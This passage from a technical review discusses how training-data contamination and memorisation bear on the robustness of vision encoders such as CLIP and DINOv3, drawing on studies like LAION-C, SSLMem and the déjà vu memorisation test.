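Pruning left many drawings in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by a largely overlapping team, measured how many. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. Photographs kept fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, had flat or simplified texture. Classifiers trained on 13,000 of these labels then sorted the rest of the data. Even with a strict threshold, at least 6.4% of the data left after pruning against all six tests were renditions, which is more than 11 million images. The figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

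The team then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had confidently identified as photographs. For comparison, they trained it on a random LAION sample of the same size, and on a version of the photograph set in which renditions replaced 13 million photographs. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. The cleaned versions of these tests contain only images that clearly belong to the intended type.

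| Training data | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on them fell by almost half on the standard tests and more than half on the cleaned ones. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The ratio between the photograph-only model and the random-sample model stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger collections, although they could not test this.

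The mixed dataset controls for the images that the strict threshold discarded as ambiguous, which made up most of LAION and might have helped with drawings. It leaves those images out too, and CLIP still recovered its accuracy on renditions. The team did not match the objects shown in photographs and renditions, so some of the gain could come from new objects instead of a new style. New objects seem unlikely to explain much of the gain, since they would probably have changed accuracy on photographs as well.

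CLIP kept its advantage on unusual photographs when it was trained on photographs alone. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them) was about the same as when it was trained on the full mixture, so exposure to drawings can't explain these results. The web's photographs may be more varied than ImageNet's, or they may already include the odd angles and cluttered rooms that make such tests hard. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

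### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the photograph-only study presents its result as a challenge to the pruning study. Pruning against a test sketch of a dog removes other sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, cars and teapots. CLIP could learn from those how sketches depict objects, learn from photographs what dogs look like, and combine the two. Training only on photographs mostly prevents this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already raised this possibility in their pruning study and noted that they were not measuring performance on a wholly unfamiliar style.

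Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this explanation by controlling which styles and objects CLIP saw. They trained small CLIP models on mostly photographic data, added different kinds of pictures while keeping the datasets at comparable sizes, and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes:

| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
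|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of objects outside the test | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, such as paintings and clip art | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects outside the test | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The gap between training on photographs alone and training with complete exposure is 24.8 points. Adding other styles closed 10.6 points of it, and adding sketches of unrelated objects closed another 6.8. Closing the remaining 7.4 required sketches of the tested classes. This matches the two LAION experiments, where removing close matches lowered performance somewhat and removing the whole style lowered it much more.

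Partial exposure can also lower accuracy. The test asks CLIP to choose among many class names. When the training data contained sketches of some of these classes but not of the ones tested, accuracy with the four other styles was 28.1%, below the 30.1% without any sketches. CLIP may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen in sketch form. Accuracy was 36.9% when those sketches were replaced with sketches of objects that were not possible answers.

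CLIP almost never managed to combine style and content on quick doodles. It recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. An analysis of the network suggested that it processed doodles largely separately from other pictures, even when the final vectors for the two looked well aligned.

The same study complicates Fang's conclusion about captions. When trained on similar mixtures of images, CLIP consistently had higher effective robustness than supervised classifiers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richer information in captions may be responsible. The models differed in both their loss and their form of supervision, so the result isn't evidence for the contrastive loss in particular. Both kinds of model became more robust as the training images covered more styles.

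Contamination can also hide differences between datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training datasets, and reported failure rates between 6.3% and 9.5% on ImageNet-R. It took this narrow range as a sign that performance on artistic images depends little on the training data. But all four datasets probably contained many such images, in which case the comparison could not show how much those images mattered.

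An encoder can still represent a style that was common in its training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) starts from the problem that CLIP's training data may already contain the test styles, and fine-tunes CLIP for unfamiliar ones. Its method encourages the encoders to represent an image's style and removes the influence of style only at the final decision. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, while an established method that trains the whole image encoder to ignore style worked worse.

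### Blur and grain on the web

The point about drawings may also apply to corruptions. ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions when they learned only from ImageNet's fairly clean images. But the web is full of out-of-focus snapshots, grainy night scenes and heavily compressed files. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar damage.

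A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C could therefore reflect training on similar images. The photograph-only experiment doesn't rule this out, because under its labelling rules grainy and blurry pictures counted as photographs if their texture was still visible. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would train one CLIP model on only the sharp, clean images in LAION and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then compare their scores on ImageNet-C.

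Li's team instead built a test that web images should not cover. Their benchmark, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs at five intensities:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a different picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** moves parts of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, slanted strokes.
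- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. With 273 photographs per class, there are about 131,000 distorted images.

The researchers checked in three ways whether these distortions are newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One check was the search for ordinary corruptions in LAION. Another compared difficulty on the same 16 classes: many models had reached a plateau on ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and more spread out. The last check used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the vectors that an encoder gives to two collections of images. With μ for the mean of each set of vectors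 and Σ for its covariance, it is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

LAION-C was about 70 from LAION by this measure, and ImageNet-C about 40.

Difficulty is the weakest of these checks, because even a familiar distortion can be hard. Li's team set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and about 92% at the highest, so a low score might mean only that little of the object is visible.

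To check whether the distorted images could be classified at all, the team fine-tuned a large CLIP model on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The images evidently still contain much usable information.

### Models and people on LAION-C

Li's team evaluated 58 vision models and also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities, with guessing at about 6%:

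| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. The best people were slightly ahead on mosaics and glitched images. About six people saw each distortion, and each person saw only two, so the 55.2% combines scores from different people.

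This is good evidence that leading models can cope with distortions they have probably never seen. A score of 98.6% on luminance checkerboards would be hard to explain by exposure alone. The result doesn't show that the models are better than human vision in general, though. Many of them had been fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, and Li's team suspect that the models recognise heavily covered objects partly from the background still visible. The models' mistakes also matched people's only loosely, scoring below 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

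The comparison provides only limited evidence that contrastive training improves robustness. The two highest-scoring models belong to the EVA family, which is trained by masked image modelling, the same broad approach as MAE. A large version of OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet, came next with 57.8%. Among smaller vision transformers, one trained on labelled images scored 47.1%, while a CLIP model trained on LAION scored 36.4%, although the CLIP model also used larger image patches. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The models differ in data, size and architecture, so their ranking doesn't show that any one loss made them robust.

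Contamination may help practical users. Someone with a cheap camera benefits from an encoder trained on many grainy images, and doesn't need it to handle mosaics. LAION-C is more relevant to faults nobody anticipated. It will stay useful only as long as developers keep its distortions out of their training data, as Li and colleagues request.

### Using CLIP to judge similarity to CLIP's data

Both the pruning experiment and the FID check measure similarity with CLIP's own representations, which makes their results harder to interpret. An encoder that ignored blur completely would give a blurred photograph the same vector as the sharp one, so blurring a collection would not change its FID from the training data, whether or not that data contained any blur. The lower FID of ImageNet-C could therefore mean that LAION contains similar corruptions, that CLIP is insensitive to them, or both.

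Pruning has a related weakness. If CLIP's vectors depend more on the object than on the style, the images closest to a sketch of a dog will be pictures of dogs, and pruning will miss sketches of other objects. This is consistent with the later count, which found millions of renditions in the pruned data.

The classifiers that sorted LAION in the photograph-only study were also built on CLIP, but the study is less exposed to this problem. Human labels defined the categories, and the researchers set the strict thresholds so that 98% of the images selected from a labelled validation set were correct. When two more people relabelled a separate test set of 3,000 images, the majority agreed with the original labels 93% of the time.

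Repeating such measurements with an unrelated encoder would be a useful check. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) did this for six ways of artificially changing the conditions in a photograph. CLIP and DINOv3, a newer encoder trained without captions, ranked the methods in the same order except for the top two, which were swapped. The distances differed a lot, though. The best method under CLIP scored 46.5 with CLIP's vectors and 96.8 with DINOv3's. By analogy, LAION-C may well still be farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is when measured with another encoder, but the values 70 and 40 have little meaning on their own.

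### DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and physical noise

Newer encoders have narrowed the gap between training with and without captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 7 billion parameters by matching views of images, without captions or negative pairs. They froze it and several competitors and fitted linear probes to ordinary ImageNet photographs. SigLIP 2 and PEcore learned from captioned images with CLIP-style contrastive training, while the other three learned from images alone. For ImageNet-C, the table gives an error score, so lower is better:

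| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 | 75.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

DINOv3 has the lowest error on corrupted images, even though PEcore and SigLIP 2 are slightly more accurate on clean ones. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 1.8 points on clean images and by 11 points on renditions, yet it has a clearly higher error on ImageNet-C. Robustness to drawings is evidently a different property from robustness to corruption, and neither requires training with negative pairs.

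Size alone doesn't explain DINOv3's result, because Web-DINO also has 7 billion parameters and does much worse. The two models differ in how their developers selected the training images and in other parts of the training method. DINOv3's low error could come from its web images, its objective or its augmentations, which overlap with some of ImageNet-C's corruptions. A score on LAION-C would be more informative than another on ImageNet-C.

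Object detection results also hint that older tests of unusual images are becoming less useful. With a detector on top of the frozen encoder, DINOv3 scored 65.6 on the standard COCO photographs and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object under six shifted conditions. The usual trend would have predicted only 29.6 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness was 36.8. DINOv3 may have done at least as well on the shifted images because its training data already contained those conditions, although COCO-O's pictures could also be easier in other ways.

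*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports a test with Gaussian noise in image forensics, where a model has to find the edited parts of a picture. The model was a version of DINOv3 adapted by training a small set of added weights. Its F1 score fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 under the strongest noise. The adapted model therefore handles this noise well, but the result doesn't show how much of that ability came from pretraining.

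Blur and noise can still help predict failures, even if they are no longer new to web-trained models. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers, including image-text, self-supervised and supervised models. They used photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed, which contain the glare, colour shifts and loss of detail that a real camera produces. For each model, they took the pictures it classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under 18 synthetic corruptions.

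The 20% of pictures that looked most at risk contained 67% of the failures under mild screen capture and 45% of those under mild print capture. The 20% with the lowest model confidence on the clean versions contained 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions therefore added some information about physical noise, but the clean pictures were already enough to predict most of the predictable failures.

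## Do encoders memorise individual training examples, and does that account for their stability?

Encoders memorise some of their training examples, which makes them look more stable on those examples than they are on new ones. Memorisation can't explain much of their stability on images outside the training set, which is what most robustness benchmarks measure. No published study appears to compare memorisation scores with accuracy on corrupted images, so the evidence on how the two are related is indirect.

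An encoder has memorised a photograph only if having that photograph in the training set changes how the encoder behaves on it. Memorisation is therefore a narrower problem than contamination by images in the same style or with the same distortion.

### Measuring memorisation without labels

Researchers can measure memorisation in a supervised classifier by training one network with a photograph and another without it, then comparing the probabilities the two networks give to the photograph's label. An encoder trained without labels outputs only a vector, and there is no correct vector to compare it with. The training losses don't provide a common measure either, because SimCLR computes its loss on the projection head's output and MAE on reconstructed pixels, not on the representation itself.

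Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, replace the label with the distance between views, because all these methods tend to bring views of one image together. Their score, SSLMem, compares encoders f trained with an image x and encoders g trained without it:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\lVert g(x')-g(x'')\rVert \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\lVert f(x')-f(x'')\rVert$$

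Here x′ and x″ are random views of x. With made-up distances, the score for three photographs might come out like this:

| Photograph | Distance between views, trained without it | Distance between views, trained with it | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car from the side | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Half-hidden vintage car | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Overturned car | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An encoder trained on all three images places the views of the ordinary car as close together as those of the vintage car, but only the vintage car's views would be further apart if its image had been left out of training. The overturned car is memorised as strongly as the vintage car, although its views are still far apart.

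Training new encoders for every image would cost too much, so Wang's team scored 5,000 images at once:

1. They split CIFAR-10's training images into 40,000 for both encoders, 5,000 candidates for f only and 5,000 substitutes for g only.
2. They trained both encoders with the same method.
3. They made five random views of each candidate and measured the distances between the views' vectors, scaled to length 1.
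4. They subtracted f's average distance from g's, then divided by the range of these differences to get scores between −1 and 1.

The substitutes matter because an encoder trained on 10% fewer images aligned views less well in general, which would have made every candidate look memorised.

The candidates' average score was 0.339 for SimCLR, 0.334 for both VICReg and DINO, and 0.307 for MAE. The first three are too close to rank, given the variation between repeated runs. A supervised ResNet-50 scored 0.327 after 10 epochs, the same as an equally accurate DINO ResNet-50, and 0.398 after 100 epochs, so memorisation is not limited to training that matches views.

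Small differences in the score mean little. In the MAE experiment, test images that neither encoder had trained on should have averaged about zero, but they averaged 0.100, about a third of the candidates' score. The paper notes that these images were in neither training set, but that doesn't explain a positive average. Also, because the score is divided by the range, one extreme image can change every other image's score.

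The most memorised images were atypical, such as oddly written digits and unusual cars and ships. The sets of most memorised images overlapped more among self-supervised methods than between self-supervised and supervised training. Memorisation kept rising after the training loss and downstream accuracy had levelled off.

### Naming an object from its background

Random cropping gives an encoder a reason to memorise. If a photograph shows a black swan on a lake, one view may contain the swan and the other only water. The encoder can bring these views together by learning that water often goes with birds, or by memorising that this particular patch of water goes with a black swan. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed a test to tell the two apart:

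1. They split ImageNet's training images into a target set, a control set and a public set with known labels.
2. They trained one encoder on the target set and a control encoder on the control set, with the same recipe.
3. From each target image with an outlined object, they cut the largest crop that contained none of the object.
4. They found the public images whose vectors were closest to the crop's, and let these images vote on what the object was.
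5. They repeated the vote with the control encoder's vectors.

If both encoders' votes are correct, the object can be inferred from the background, as a basketball can be from a basketball court. If only the target encoder's vote is correct, the image counts as memorised. One crop showed only the water beside a dam. The nearest public images all showed dams when a SimCLR encoder trained on that photograph was used, but included sea turtles and submarines when the control encoder was used.

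After 1,000 epochs of VICReg training on 300,000 images, the target encoder's vote was right and the control encoder's was wrong for more than 15% of the images. The reverse was true for less than 5%, presumably by chance, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that the target encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set. For the 1% of crops with the most confident votes, the target encoder was right nearly 95% of the time.

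They also computed a déjà vu score, the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of crops where each was most confident. The score rose from under 10 points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000. The gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training images and on new ones stayed about the same throughout that period, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the increase.

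The training method made a large difference. VICReg and Barlow Twins scored over 30 points, while SimCLR and BYOL scored 10 or less, and BYOL scored below even a supervised network. SimCLR is the only one of these four self-supervised methods that uses negative pairs, so negative pairs do not explain the high scores. These scores were all measured at the projection head. VICReg scored much lower at the encoder's output, the part engineers keep, but the team could still reconstruct some training images from that output.

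SSLMem and the déjà vu test measure different things. When Wang's team ran both on CIFAR-10, MAE had the lowest SSLMem score of three methods but the highest share of memorised images in the déjà vu test, at 27.4% against 25.5% for DINO and 25.2% for VICReg. MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches, which may link backgrounds to objects especially strongly.

The need for a control encoder makes the test impractical for published models, which were usually trained on all the available data. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the control encoder with a simpler classifier that learns to guess objects from backgrounds. By this test, published VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO encoders, trained on all of ImageNet, memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that this is because of the larger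 training set. However, Meehan's team had found almost no change in the déjà vu score between training sets of 100,000 and 500,000 images. The simpler test is more reliable for averages than for single images, because different control models agreed on only about 40% of individual cases.

### Captions that CLIP memorises

CLIP trains on images paired with captions, so the déjà vu test has to be adapted. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, start from the caption of a training image and find the public images closest to it in CLIP's representation space. They then check how many objects from the training image also appear in those public images. For example, a training image captioned "lunch on the terrace" might also show a parasol, a dog and a bicycle. If CLIP retrieves pictures with all three, and a control model trained on other pairs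 does not, CLIP has probably memorised the pair.

The measure of memorisation across a whole training set is the share of pairs for which CLIP's guesses are more precise than the control's, minus the share for which they are less precise. Without memorisation this gap would be zero. After 200 epochs on 10 million pairs it was 9.1 points. The gap shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, though some pairs remained strongly memorised. Hiding 30% of each caption during training reduced the gap from 9.1 points to 3.4, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

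Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapt SSLMem to CLIP instead. For an image I and its caption T, they take the similarity s of the pair and subtract the average similarities to unrelated captions t and unrelated images i:

$$A(f,I,T) = s\big(f(I),f(T)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,s\big(f(I),f(t)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{i}\,s\big(f(i),f(T)\big)$$

The CLIPMem score of an image I and its caption T is A(f, I, T) − A(g, I, T), where the model f trained on the pair and g did not. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the caption "my new kitchen". A model trained on this pair might give it A = 0.5, and a model trained on other pairs might give it −0.1, for a CLIPMem of 0.6. A correctly captioned photograph of a dog might get 0.6 and 0.5, for a CLIPMem of only 0.1.

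The researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidate pairs. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others. Atypical and distorted images also tended to score highly, even with correct captions. If blurred photographs are rare in a training set, an encoder might therefore memorise each one without learning to handle blur in general, though nobody has tested this.

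### When memorisation helps and when it harms

Memorising a rare example can help an encoder, whereas memorising a wrong caption wastes capacity at best, because the caption contains no useful information about other images. If a training set contains only one photograph of some breed of dog, for example, the encoder can learn about that breed only from that photograph. Vitaly Feldman made this argument for supervised learning, where rare groups of examples can together make up a large part of the data.

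Wang, Kaleem and colleagues tested the value of memorised images by removing them and training again. When they removed between 500 and 16,000 of MAE's CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy fell further if they took the most memorised images than if they took random ones. This held on CIFAR-10 itself and on two other datasets. They then repeated the test with ImageNet and measured both classification and segmentation:

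| Images removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 45.4 |
| 10,000 at random | 68.91% | 45.1 |
| 10,000 most memorised | 68.33% | 44.8 |
| 20,000 at random | 67.58% | 44.4 |
| 20,000 most memorised | 66.51% | 43.8 |

The effect is in a consistent direction, but the extra loss of accuracy is only about a point, roughly the size of the reported standard deviations. The experiment also can't distinguish between memorising unusual images and learning general features from them, because removing the images prevents both.

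Two further experiments reduced memorisation without removing any images. Penalising views that were too close lowered both memorisation and accuracy. So did differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image and adds noise to the weight updates. Its strictest setting cut the SSLMem score from 0.307 to 0.107 and accuracy from 69.4% to 33.7%. Both methods also disrupt ordinary learning, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that memorisation itself was useful.

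Wang, Dziedzic and their co-authors trained CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, then trained it again without the pairs that had the highest CLIPMem scores. Removing up to 100 pairs raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. Somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, accuracy fell below what it was when random pairs were removed instead. The researchers suggest that the highest-scoring pairs mostly have wrong captions, and that further removals start to take out unusual but correct examples.

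CLIP can also memorise less and be more accurate without any training data being removed. Choosing among five captions for each image, instead of always using the same one, lowered the average CLIPMem score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised the probe's accuracy from 63.11% to 64.88%. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the caption vectors during training had a similar effect. This made the training more robust to imprecise captions, but the team didn't test the encoder on noisy images.

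### The gap between training and test accuracy

Memorisation could also inflate the accuracy of a probe on its own training images. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, study the usual procedure of training an encoder without labels and then fitting a simple classifier to labelled versions of the same images. They split the gap between training and test accuracy by imagining a second run in which a small share η of the labels is replaced at random. Four accuracies matter, all judged against the original labels. The figures below follow from their published results for a SimCLR ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with η = 5%:

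| Symbol | Classifier's training labels | Images it is tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Correct | All training images | 93.97% |
| Train(η) | 5% random | All training images | 93.75% |
| NTrain(η) | 5% random | Training images with wrong labels | 92.97% |
| Test | Correct | New images | 92.00% |

Each step down the table is one term of the decomposition:

$$\text{Train}-\text{Test} \;\le\; \underbrace{[\text{Train}-\text{Train}(\eta)]_+}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{[\text{Train}(\eta)-\text{NTrain}(\eta)]_+}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{[\text{NTrain}(\eta)-\text{Test}]_+}_{\text{rationality}}$$

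The plus signs mean that negative values count as zero. Without them, the terms would add up to exactly the gap on the left, and replacing a negative term with zero can only increase the sum. Here the terms are 0.22, 0.78 and 0.97 points, and the total gap is 1.97 points.

The robustness term concerns wrong labels and has nothing to do with blurred or grainy images. The memorisation term is also about labels. It measures how much worse the classifier does on images whose wrong labels it was trained on, and Bansal and colleagues prove that it is at most

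$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of training images and C measures how much the classifier's mistakes reveal about the altered labels. The size of the encoder doesn't enter the bound, because the encoder never receives the labels. In the SimCLR example the bound is 15.75 points, far above the actual 0.78. When all the labels were random, a linear classifier on SimCLR's vectors fitted only 22% of them, while earlier researchers had found that a fully supervised network could fit 100%.

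An encoder can therefore memorise its training images and still have a small memorisation term. Bansal and colleagues describe an extreme case where an encoder gives every training image an excellent vector and every other image a vector of zeros. A linear classifier would do well on the training images, even the mislabelled ones, but no better than guessing on new images. This failure would appear entirely in the rationality term, which compares accuracy on mislabelled training images with accuracy on new images. That term was 0.97 points for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on ImageNet, so these encoders are far from the extreme case.

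### Stability on training images and on new ones

An encoder that memorised every training image could look perfectly stable when tested on those same images. If it recognised every noisy copy and returned the same vector as for the original, the distance between the clean and noisy versions would be zero, and the test could not distinguish it from a robust encoder.

Real encoders show a milder form of the problem. By the definition of SSLMem, the distance between views of a training image equals the distance in an encoder trained without that image, minus the memorisation score before rescaling. For the vintage car in the made-up example, this is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. An engineer who measured stability on the training set would record 0.20, but a similar car outside the training set would probably have views about 0.60 apart. Stability should therefore be measured on held-out images, where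 closeness is evidence of robustness, because closeness on training images reflects both robustness and memorisation. Memorisation should be measured separately, with a control encoder.

The same problem arises with noise that was absent from training. Wang, Kaleem and their co-authors trained SimCLR without noise augmentations and computed its SSLMem score from image copies with added Gaussian noise. The score was 0.321, nearly as high as the 0.339 with the training augmentations. An encoder therefore keeps noisy copies of an image closer together if it trained on the clean image, even though it never trained on the noise. The rescaled score doesn't show how large this effect is relative to the total distance, or whether it changes any classifications.

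ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C both use held-out photographs, so memorisation can't directly explain good results on them for encoders trained only on the matching training sets. CLIP may be an exception because web collections contain copies of some test images. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on that benchmark fell by only 5.4 points. Many of the removed images were not copies, so memorised copies probably account for less than 5.4 points.

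There is also some evidence that bringing views closer together doesn't require more memorisation. VICReg's loss includes a weight on matching views, and Meehan's team found that raising it above the recommended value greatly reduced the déjà vu score but hardly changed a probe's accuracy on new images. If memorisation were the main source of stability, raising this weight should have increased memorisation. However, they didn't measure stability under corruption in this experiment.

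Researchers could test this directly by adapting the removal experiments. They would train one encoder without the most memorised images and another without the same number of random images, then test both on corrupted held-out photographs. They would need to account for accuracy on clean photographs, since removing memorised images lowers it.
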